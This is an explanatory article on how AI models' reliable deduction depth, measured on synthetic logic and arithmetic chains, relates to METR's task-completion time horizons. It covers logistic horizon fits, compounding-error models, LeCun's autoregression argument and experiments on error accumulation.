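# Deductive Reasoning Depth and the Growth of AI Agents' Task Horizons

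## The two measures: steps of deduction and hours of human work

Reliable reasoning depth and task horizon both measure how far an AI model can go before it fails. Reasoning depth is measured on computer-generated logic and arithmetic problems. Researchers lengthen the chain of reasoning a problem needs until the model stops getting the answer right, and they report the number of steps. Task horizon is measured on practical work, mostly software engineering, and is expressed as how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate drops below a stated level. Task horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. An obvious guess is that models handle longer tasks because they can sustain longer chains of reasoning, and testing it requires care about what each measure counts.

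### Deduction and its depth

A deduction draws a conclusion that cannot be false if its premises are true. Take an invented person, Orla, with one fact and three rules:

- Orla is a dax.
- If Orla is a dax, then Orla is a fep.
- If Orla is a fep, then Orla is a zorb.
- If Orla is a zorb, then Orla is a quil.

The question is whether Orla is a quil. The fact and the first rule give "Orla is a fep". That result and the second rule give "Orla is a zorb", which together with the third rule gives "Orla is a quil", so the answer is yes. Each step after the first needs the result of the previous one, so the steps must come in order. Deduction depth is the number of inference steps that must come in order for this reason, which here is three.

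Depth is the number of inferences in a proof's longest chain, not the total number. Suppose the second rule reads "If Orla is a fep and a mool, then Orla is a zorb", and another fact and rule show that Orla is a mool. The proof now takes four inferences, but its longest chain is still three, because a reasoner can derive "fep" and "mool" in either order. Three unconnected one-step questions about Orla would have a depth of one.

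*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, a problem generator that lets the experimenter set the depth of the proof. The program starts from a conclusion, adds premises that would establish it, then adds premises for those premises until it reaches the chosen depth. The statements at the bottom become the facts of the problem. Each new premise uses a made-up word that occurs nowhere else, so there is only one route to each conclusion and a model cannot rely on what it already knows about real things. The program builds a proof of the same depth for every option in a multiple-choice question. It then breaks all but one of these proofs by deleting a randomly chosen fact or rule or, where the logic includes "not", by reversing part of one.

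The experimenter sets the number of options separately, and also the logic, which ranges over five levels from bare if-then rules to rules with "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Even so, depth is not perfectly isolated. A deeper proof contains more rules, so the text grows along with the depth, and a model that fails on a very deep problem may simply have lost its place. (Wang and colleagues call the number of steps the reasoning "horizon", which has nothing to do with hours.)

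A model's reliable depth is the largest depth at which its success rate still meets a stated threshold. For example, if a model solved 80% of problems at depth 14 and 50% at depth 30, its reliable depth would be 14 at the 80% threshold and 30 at the 50% threshold. The threshold has to be well above the score a model would get by guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. A 50% threshold would therefore be worthless for two-option problems.

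These problems are closed-form, meaning that the text gives all the information at the start and the model answers without tools or outside feedback. Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, so they can state "Orla is a fep" and build on it. Such problems also suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct. ScaleLogic has an unlimited supply of problems and an exact check, but the check covers only the final answer, so a model that picks the right option by faulty steps gets the same reward.

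### Putting human experts on the clock

An agent is a model that acts through tools in repeated turns, reading the results of each action before it takes the next. In software work, a program called a scaffold passes the model's command to a computer, returns the output, and asks for the next command. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the task horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study of such agents done at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. These agents, too, could reason in a chain of thought before each command, so both measures allow this kind of reasoning.

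The study used 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single actions that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats takes 56 minutes, and the programmer has to infer the rules from examples. One of the longest tasks takes about eight hours and involves making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster on a graphics processor.

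Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity made timed attempts at most of these tasks. They had about five years of experience on average, and the study drew on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of 30 and 120 minutes is 60 minutes, while the ordinary mean is 75. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Seven machine-learning research tasks are instead counted as eight hours each, and an agent passes one if it matches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

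Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers converted the automatic scores into passes and failures. METR has since settled on six runs per task, according to its running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From pass rates to a horizon

Agents pass fewer tasks as the tasks get longer. METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that falls from 1 towards 0. For an agent with parameters h and β, and a task that takes a human the time t, the chance of success is

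p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

An equivalent form is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as t increases past h. Both are fitted separately for each agent, using the values that make its observed passes and failures most probable. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the fit.

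The task horizon at any other success rate is the value of t at which the curve passes through that rate. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the general solution:

horizon at rate p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For an 80% success rate, the bracket equals 1/4. An agent with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86 therefore has an 80% horizon of 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or about 24 minutes. On this curve, it has a 64% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The fivefold gap between the two horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An agent with the same h but a steeper curve, β = 2, would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

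The formula's 99% horizon, 34 seconds for the first agent, is not credible. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even the 80% horizon partly follows from the 50% one, because two parameters describe the whole curve. METR showed how odd the results can be by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The fitted curve was steeper because the data no longer included the few failures on easy tasks.

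### Two hours of what?

In the January note, METR described the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes people two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster, METR explains, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could work on them side by side. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

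METR records how long a person took on a task, whatever the person was doing, and does not count the dependent steps, so the horizon is further from deduction depth than the word "serial" suggests. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of timed attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The people also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. A language model may need very little of that time.

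Fixed overhead of this sort could help explain why tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found this pattern in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which re-analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models and let difficulty vary freely with human time. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

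Tasks of equal length also vary widely in difficulty for an agent. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model passed every run on roughly a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore largely reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only partly chance variation between runs.

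The human times are rough too. By METR's estimate, four in five single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four in five expert guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks depend most on guesses. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Noise makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, which inflates the best agents' horizons. Leaving out failed human attempts lowers horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that counting the failures raises them by 28–47%. Trends in the horizon are more reliable than any single value. In the same analysis, the doubling time (how long the best measured horizon takes to double as new generations of models appear) changed by less than 10% under every variation.

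METR also acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary jobs. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, they involve no other agents, and very few carry a penalty for a single mistake. The people timed were new to the material. On a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Horizons also vary by subject. METR estimated that those for mathematics were close to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times lower.

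METR regards any measurement above 16 hours on the 228-task suite as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

### Steps against minutes

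| | Reliable depth | Task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Inference steps | Minutes or hours of a human expert's time |
| Source of the difficulty scale | A generator fixes the depth exactly | People work against the clock, or experts estimate |
| Setting | Closed-form problem without tools | Agent with tools, over many turns |
| After a wrong step | The model has to notice unaided | The computer's output may expose the error |

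Steps of deduction don't convert to hours of human work at a fixed rate. A person could follow Orla through ten rules in perhaps a minute, while ten dependent training runs in a machine-learning experiment can fill a working day. Tools also complicate the comparison. A person would need hours to follow a chain of a thousand if-then rules, but an agent that can run code could do it with a short program. Depth tests a model's own reasoning only as long as the problem stays closed-form. In agent tasks, a closer counterpart is interaction depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because each depends on output the agent has just read. This is different from work, which is the total number of operations.

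Nobody has yet fitted both trends to the same models over several years. The trends could be related in three ways, and more than one may be true.

A single mechanism may drive both measures. If a long task is essentially a long chain of dependent steps, then step accuracy (the chance that a model performs one step correctly) limits how far the model gets on either measure, because small error rates compound. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which first announced the horizon, leaned towards this explanation, suggesting that agents have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps. If this explanation is right, the two measures should rise together, and training a model on deeper deduction alone should lengthen its task horizon.

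Alternatively, a common cause may raise both reasoning depth and task horizon, without either affecting the other. One candidate is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because programs can check solutions to both logic puzzles and METR tasks. Kwa and colleagues named reinforcement learning on outcomes as a possible reason for the faster growth in task horizons since 2024. Another candidate is general capability, the common factor behind a model's scores on many benchmarks, which the research group Epoch AI estimates in its Epoch Capabilities Index. If a common cause explains the link, models that reason more deeply would still have longer horizons, but the correlation should weaken among models with similar training and equal general capability.

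The measures may also diverge. Kwa and colleagues credited the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, and only part of that list is deduction. An agent can read an error message and try again, but in a closed-form proof, a wrong step that the model fails to catch will usually spoil the answer. A model could gain hours of horizon by getting better at fixing mistakes, without any gain in reliable depth. It could also learn to follow far longer proofs and still abandon software tasks halfway through.

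## Theory: how small errors add up over many steps

Suppose a model performs every step of a chain correctly with the same probability p, whatever happened on the steps before. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and a chain of n steps with probability

p^n.

At p = 0.99, the three steps from "Orla is a dax" to "Orla is a quil" all succeed 97% of the time, while a chain of 100 such steps succeeds 37% of the time.

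The formula also runs backwards, from a chosen success rate s to the longest chain a model can manage at that rate. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n · ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state this result as Proposition 1 of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They call n the "horizon length", but n counts steps, so it corresponds to reliable depth.

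With a step accuracy of 99%, the reliable depth n is about 69 steps at a 50% success rate and 22 at an 80% success rate. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the first figure to about 138. When the error rate ε = 1 − p is small, reliable depth is roughly inversely proportional to it, because ln(p) is very close to −ε. The depth is then about 0.69/ε at the 50% threshold and 0.22/ε at the 80% threshold. Even at a 10% error rate, this approximation overstates the depth at the 50% threshold by only about 5%.

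The derivation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration, and their own experiments depart from it.

### Small gains, long reach

The table shows the step accuracy a model needs for each doubling of its reliable depth at 50%.

| Reliable depth (steps) | Step accuracy needed | Gain over the row above |
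|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.09% | |
| 8 | 91.70% | 7.6 points |
| 16 | 95.76% | 4.1 points |
| 32 | 97.86% | 2.1 points |
| 64 | 98.92% | 1.1 points |
| 128 | 99.46% | 0.5 points |
| 256 | 99.73% | 0.3 points |

On a test of 1,000 one-step questions, the last doubling would raise the score from about 995 correct answers to 997, a difference chance alone could easily produce. The "illusion" in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper refers to this pattern, in which scores on short tasks can flatten while the length of the chain a model can complete keeps doubling.

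Whether progress looks slow therefore depends on how it is measured. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code after each stretch of work that would take a human a few hours, and wants fewer failures between checks. That engineer gains less and less from better models, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to finish the longest tasks it can at a tolerable failure rate, and the length of those tasks has no upper limit.

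Smaller gains are not necessarily easier to achieve, though. Each row of the table halves the error rate, and the algebra doesn't explain why developers should manage that at regular intervals. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that the regularity comes from growth in training compute. Error typically falls as a power law in compute, so multiplying compute by a fixed factor cuts the error by a fixed fraction. Developers have increased compute exponentially, so error should fall exponentially over time and the horizon should rise exponentially.

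This accounts for the shape of the trend better than for its speed. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that under a standard scaling law for language models, halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much compute. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that task horizons double every seven months. If each doubling required halving the error, compute would have to grow about 2,000-fold a year. It has grown far more slowly, even with a generous allowance for better algorithms. Either errors on whole steps fall much faster than the scaling law implies, or something other than step accuracy has also lengthened the horizon.

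### An argument that language models were doomed

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who also worked at Meta at the time, had earlier used the same equation to argue against language models, in a debate at the university in March 2023 and again at MIT that July. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), the slides from the MIT talk, shows all possible texts as a tree, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If each token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This probability shrinks exponentially as n grows, and LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

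Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is sound. For any fixed error rate e above zero, a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. But e can change from one generation of models to the next. Miranda calculates that an answer has even odds of being correct at about 70 tokens if the error rate is 1%, and at about 700 if it is 0.1%. LeCun asked what happens to longer answers at a given error rate. Sinha and colleagues asked how far a model can get as the error rate falls, which the same formula answers but which, unlike LeCun's question, concerns a trend across models.

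It is also unclear whether a wrong token always makes the answer wrong. Under LeCun's formula, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens has a 50% chance of being correct only if e is about 0.007%. Models that reason at such length and still reach the right answer must either have an extremely low rate of fatal errors or recover from many of their mistakes. Miranda proposes fitting success rates at different lengths with both LeCun's formula and a model in which the system can return from a wrong path, to see which fits better. The second should fit well where an automatic checker, such as the proof-checking language Lean, rejects bad steps and the AI can try again.

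LeCun has since changed his argument. In September 2025, he added the words "assuming independence of errors" to the formula in his slides (LeCun, 2025). His April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), left out the formula and argued instead that agents built on language models cannot predict the effects of their actions, and so cannot plan by searching for actions that work. Falling error rates on familiar steps would not answer this argument, because it concerns which steps such agents can take at all.

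### From steps to minutes

To turn reliable depth into a task horizon, the model needs one more number. Let c be the number of error-prone steps in one minute of human work. A task that takes a person t minutes then contains ct steps, and an agent completes it with probability p^(ct). Solving for t as before gives

task horizon = ln(s) / (c · ln(p)) = reliable depth / c.

For example, suppose software work contains one error-prone step every two minutes, so that c = 0.5. An agent with 99% step accuracy has a 50% horizon of 138 minutes (69 steps) and an 80% horizon of 44 minutes (22 steps). Halving its error rate doubles both horizons.

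Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, derived the same curve by assuming a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate here is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, with minutes measured in human working time. In the example it is about 0.5% per minute. The 50% horizon then behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord used this to explain why an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours can't reach a sixteen-hour horizon by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row. It has to succeed at both, and the chance of that is only 25%.

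Ord's account doesn't require a definition of a step. The predicted success rate is the same whether an hour of work counts as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks. However, only the product of c and the error rate can be inferred from a horizon. For example, an agent that takes one step every two minutes and makes errors on 1% of steps has the same horizon as an agent that takes five steps every minute and makes errors on 0.1% of them.

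Measuring step accuracy separately, on synthetic chains, only partly solves this, because applying an if-then rule may be far easier than deciding which file to edit. If every model were ten times as error-prone on software steps as on deductions, c could account for the difference by counting each software step as ten deductions. But if the ratio were ten for one model and three for another, no single c would convert depth into minutes for both.

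### What the simple model predicts

If c is constant across tasks and models, reliable depth and task horizon should have the same doubling time at every success rate, because dividing by a constant moves a line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Ord notes that Kwa and colleagues first estimated doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. This match is encouraging but weak evidence, since any success curve that keeps its shape as models improve would produce it.

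Models should also rank in the same order on both measures, apart from measurement noise. Testing this prediction could more easily refute the theory than confirm it, because a common cause would also produce the same order.

The last prediction is that the 50% length should be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times the 80% length, whether length is measured in steps or minutes. This ratio should be the same for weak and strong models because both p and c cancel out.

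For agents, this number does not match the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured, but the model assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard, which they are not. If they were, and errors were independent, GPT-5 would have passed all six runs on at most about 6% of the tasks close to its 50% horizon, far below the roughly one third that METR reported.

Differences in task difficulty alone can increase the ratio of the 50% time horizon to the 80% horizon. For example, an agent might face equal numbers of two kinds of task, failing at a constant rate within each, with a half-life of 30 minutes on one kind and eight hours on the other. Its average success rate falls to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at about 91 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. The hard tasks cause nearly all the early failures, while the easy tasks keep the average up later.

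Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever the 50% horizon on METR's logistic curve is at least four times the 80% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve. So does a mixture of tasks whose failure rates rise as the agent works. A horizon curve alone therefore cannot show how the risk of failure changes within a task, however precisely researchers measure the curve. Several later analyses, including one by Ord in 2026, took such curves as evidence that the failure rate declines within a task, an inference Zhao disputes.

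Synthetic chains offer a fairer test of the 3.1 ratio, because a generator can make every step the same kind of step.

### When the assumptions fail

Step accuracy may change along the chain. If a model becomes less reliable as the preceding text grows, long chains fail sooner than its accuracy on the first few steps would suggest, and the 50% and 80% lengths move closer together. For example, if the hazard rate rises in proportion to the number of steps completed, the ratio of the 50% length to the 80% length drops from 3.1 to about 1.8. A falling hazard rate raises the ratio above 3.1.

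Sinha and colleagues found that some models make more errors once their own earlier errors are in the context, a tendency they call self-conditioning. This does not affect the formula, which assumes that one error fails the task, because the task has already failed by the time self-conditioning begins. Self-conditioning reduces the length of task a model can complete only where mistakes are repairable, by making recovery harder.

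Of the assumptions, independence has been tested most directly. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks that involve calling simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models attempted each task alone and in chains of up to 20. Multiplying the pass rates for the separate tasks gives the success rate expected if errors are independent. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates were both 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41%, but the actual rate was 74%. These figures exclude environments in which no model passed some of the chains. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, across all the full-length environments, the predicted rate was 35% and the actual rate was 73%.

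Wan and colleagues give two explanations. First, a model that handles the early tasks in an environment tends to handle the later ones, so failures are concentrated in a few runs instead of spread evenly across all of them. Second, the grader checks only the final task and the earlier results that later tasks depend on. Successful runs on the 20-task chains made a median of 14 calls, so many of the 20 steps did not have to go right. The 33-point gap therefore overstates how far the steps depart from independence.

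The pattern of failures is stronger evidence against an equal risk of error at every step. In 169 of the 219 failed runs on these chains, the agent did all the required work correctly and then gave a faulty final answer. Of those 169 runs, 167 came from two of the nine environments.

If a model can repair its errors, its reach depends on the rate of uncorrected errors. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten before they do any damage. Its 50% reach rises from 69 steps to 693. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contains a fuller model in which survival over long runs depends mainly on how often the agent detects and fixes its mistakes. Of the four failures, this may be the most damaging to a comparison of the two trends, since only agents get outside feedback. Better use of that feedback would lengthen task horizons without increasing reasoning depth,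 so the doubling times would differ and the rankings could too.

Finally, c may not be constant. The time people spend reading instructions, for example, may contain almost no error-prone steps. Suppose a task ten times as long generally contains only five times as many error-prone steps. The task horizon would then double in about 70% of the time reliable depth takes to double. The 50% horizon would be about five times the 80% horizon, in the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues observed, even if every step had the same error rate and tasks of equal length were equally difficult.

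The number of steps per minute can also depend on the agent. An agent that writes a whole program in a single action may have fewer chances to fail than one that edits line by line, although each action may be more likely to fail. If newer agents need fewer error-prone steps to do work that takes a human an hour, their horizons will grow faster than their reliable depth.

### A baseline rather than a law

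Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks and judged that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline that researchers keep until the data depart from it. Chen and colleagues emphasise cases in which agents either do well or break down completely, with little in between. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business over very long runs, capable models usually make a profit. But every model has some runs in which it gets stuck in a loop of confusion and rarely recovers, and these failures show no clear link to the context window filling up.

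This example is weaker evidence against compounding than Chen and colleagues suggest, because a small, constant chance of irreversible breakdown at each step would also leave most runs intact and ruin a few. *Strained Coherence*, a study of coding agents, is stronger evidence because it found measurable signs of trouble before failure. If the risk at each step were independent of earlier steps, there would be no such warning signs.

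Chen and colleagues also conclude that when errors do not compound, the result is not a gentler decline. Performance on the chains in *APIFlow-Bench*, however, declined more gently than independent errors would predict, although the lenient grading explains some of that. No general theory yet covers both kinds of departure from compounding, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether one exists or whether the answer depends on how the agent fails.

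## Laboratory tests of how many steps models can chain

The p^n formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant along a chain and that one error doesn't make the next more likely. Experimenters can check both assumptions on synthetic tasks, because they set the length of each chain and know the right answer after every step. The same tasks also measure reliable depth directly. The results range from fewer than ten steps to more than 2,000, partly because experimenters count different things as a step.

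### Adding up numbers from a dictionary

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to isolate what they call execution, the carrying out of steps already decided. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total that starts at zero, and reports the new total. If "chair" stands for 40, "river" for −15 and "apple" for 7, the right answers for those three words are 40, 25 and 32. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so any failure must be in execution.

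Seven open-weight models attempted the task, four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and three from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They had to answer directly, without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would produce that result, but the model's first-turn accuracy was well above that, so its accuracy must have fallen in later turns. The scores for individual turns confirm the decline.

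The first turn is an easy baseline, though, because adding a number to zero takes no arithmetic. Later sums are a little harder, since the total typically drifts into the hundreds within 15 turns. These differences in difficulty alone may explain some of the early decline. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones in the same family, even where both were nearly perfect on the first turn. The theory predicts this pattern when small differences in step accuracy compound.

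### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy could fall over many turns because the text grows longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then scored its answer at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

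With a flawless history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which shows the effect of length alone. Adding errors to the history lowered their accuracy further, an effect called self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. The experimenters set the error rate themselves, so hard problems that cause both early and late mistakes can't explain this decline.

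Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Another possibility is that earlier reasoning is dropped from the history, so each turn starts fresh. This second explanation fits the models' reasoning, which did not refer back to previous answers, and a separate experiment in which a non-reasoning model lasted longer when it saw only the most recent turns. Telling models to recheck their work was much less effective. Gemma models improved at first but then filled their context windows, while the reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

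Self-conditioning is therefore best established for models that answer without reasoning, whereas most current agents reason before they act. Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar effect in agents by reading annotated records of failed runs. They looked for agents repeating earlier mistakes until the run collapsed, and judged that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores). An agent that couldn't do the task might leave the same record, so these percentages are much weaker evidence than the rewritten histories.

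### More than 2,000 additions in one turn

In a further test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once to find the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model got past six words, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. Among the leading reasoning models of mid-2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, xAI's Grok 4 384, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 2,176. If errors were equally likely at every step, Gemini 2.5 Pro would make about one uncorrected error in 540 steps and GPT-5 about one in 9,750.

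In a smaller experiment with Gemma 3 12B, Sinha and colleagues sampled several direct answers at each turn, using about as many tokens in total as a chain of thought, and took the majority answer. This improved results only marginally. The benefit of a chain of thought seems to come from working in sequence, with each intermediate result available to the next step, and not just from writing more text.

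The 2,176 additions, however, have a deduction depth of only 12, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must come in order. Numbers can be added in any grouping, so someone could add them in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and finish in 12 rounds. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that summing a list is in TC0, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is, so a language model could in principle learn to do it without any sequential reasoning. This objection doesn't apply to the version with one word per turn, because the model doesn't see the next word until it has answered.

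They repeated the single-turn test with a chain of two-by-two matrices to be multiplied, a problem that theorists generally believe lies outside TC0. No model could multiply even two matrices without a chain of thought, and reasoning again let models handle substantially longer chains. This calculation is harder, but its steps still don't have to be done strictly one after another. The matrices can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order, so the number of necessary rounds again grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

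### A rising error rate on permutation puzzles

Longer chains should reveal whether the risk of error grows from step to step. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on puzzles with 8, 12 or 16 numbers in a row. The model must turn one arrangement into another by swapping neighbouring numbers, and write down the arrangement after every swap. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranged from 1 to 60. A program applies the model's swaps and accepts any sequence that produces the correct final arrangement, even if it is longer than necessary. Every model's accuracy fell below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31.

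To describe the decline, Guo and colleagues let the error rate rise in a straight line with the position d in the chain:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ · d / L.

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ controls how fast it rises, and L is the number of steps over which the model supposedly keeps a usable grip on its own earlier results. Adding up the risks over d steps gives an approximate upper limit on the chance of a chain without errors:

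exp(−ε₀ · d − γ · d² / (2L)).

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted values are ε₀ = 0.02 and γ/L = 0.001, so the error rate starts at 2% and reaches 4% by step 20. At depth 10 the expression gives exp(−0.25), or 78%, which matches what Guo and colleagues measured. At depth 30 it gives exp(−1.05), or 35%, and they measured 34%. A constant error rate that matched the result at depth 10 would predict 0.78³, or about 47%, at depth 30. The measured result is 13 points lower, which is evidence that the error rate rises. Guo and colleagues also rejected the constant-error model in a statistical test on 5,000 puzzles.

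The close match is limited evidence for the curve, because the curve's parameters come from the same results. The data also determine only the ratio γ/L. Guo and colleagues assumed the separate values γ = 0.15 and L = 150, so the figure of 150 steps was not measured. A formula with an extra parameter fits the data slightly better.

GPT-4o's fitted curve crosses 80% success at a depth of about 9 and 50% at about 22, so the ratio of its 50% length to its 80% length is roughly 2.5. A constant error rate per step would give a ratio of 3.1, and the ratios of METR's agents are higher than that. GPT-4o's results on these puzzles show no sign of whatever raises the agents' ratios.

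Longer rows of numbers could also explain GPT-4o's decline, without the error rate rising along the chain. Eight numbers never need more than 28 swaps, so the deeper puzzles use longer rows. Each step then means copying out more numbers, so the risk of error per step could be constant within each puzzle but higher in the deeper ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that puzzle size and depth rise together. As a control, they point to tasks that set the two separately, including simulations of simple machines and logic circuits, on which GPT-4o reached 50% at depths of 21 and 23. These results make the estimate of reliable depth more credible, but provide little evidence about whether errors become more frequent along a chain.

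The number of swaps in these puzzles can also overstate deduction depth, because some swaps don't depend on each other. For example, swapping the first two numbers and swapping the last two can happen in either order or at the same time. Any arrangement of 16 numbers can be sorted in 16 rounds of simultaneous swaps, so a 60-swap puzzle needs at most 16 sequential rounds.

Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o and similar models also made errors in clusters. The error rate was 8.9% after a faulty step and 3.1% after a correct one. This resembles self-conditioning, but the researchers did not insert the errors, so the difficulty of some puzzles could also explain the clusters.

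Guo and colleagues think the decline occurs because a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, spreads more thinly as the chain grows. In five open-weight models, attention became more diffuse with each step, and accuracy was lower where attention was more diffuse. But by their own calculation, the measured change accounts for only about 11% of the increase in error that the formula requires, and they did not measure the mechanism they propose for the rest. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 5,000 optimal solutions, which raised its accuracy beyond depth 20 by only 0.9 points. They read this as a sign of an "architectural ceiling", but one small model and 5,000 examples can't establish a ceiling for transformers in general. The small reasoning model o3-mini outperformed its larger relative o3, 31 to 29, which they attribute to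 reasoning strategies that take it further than architecture alone would predict.

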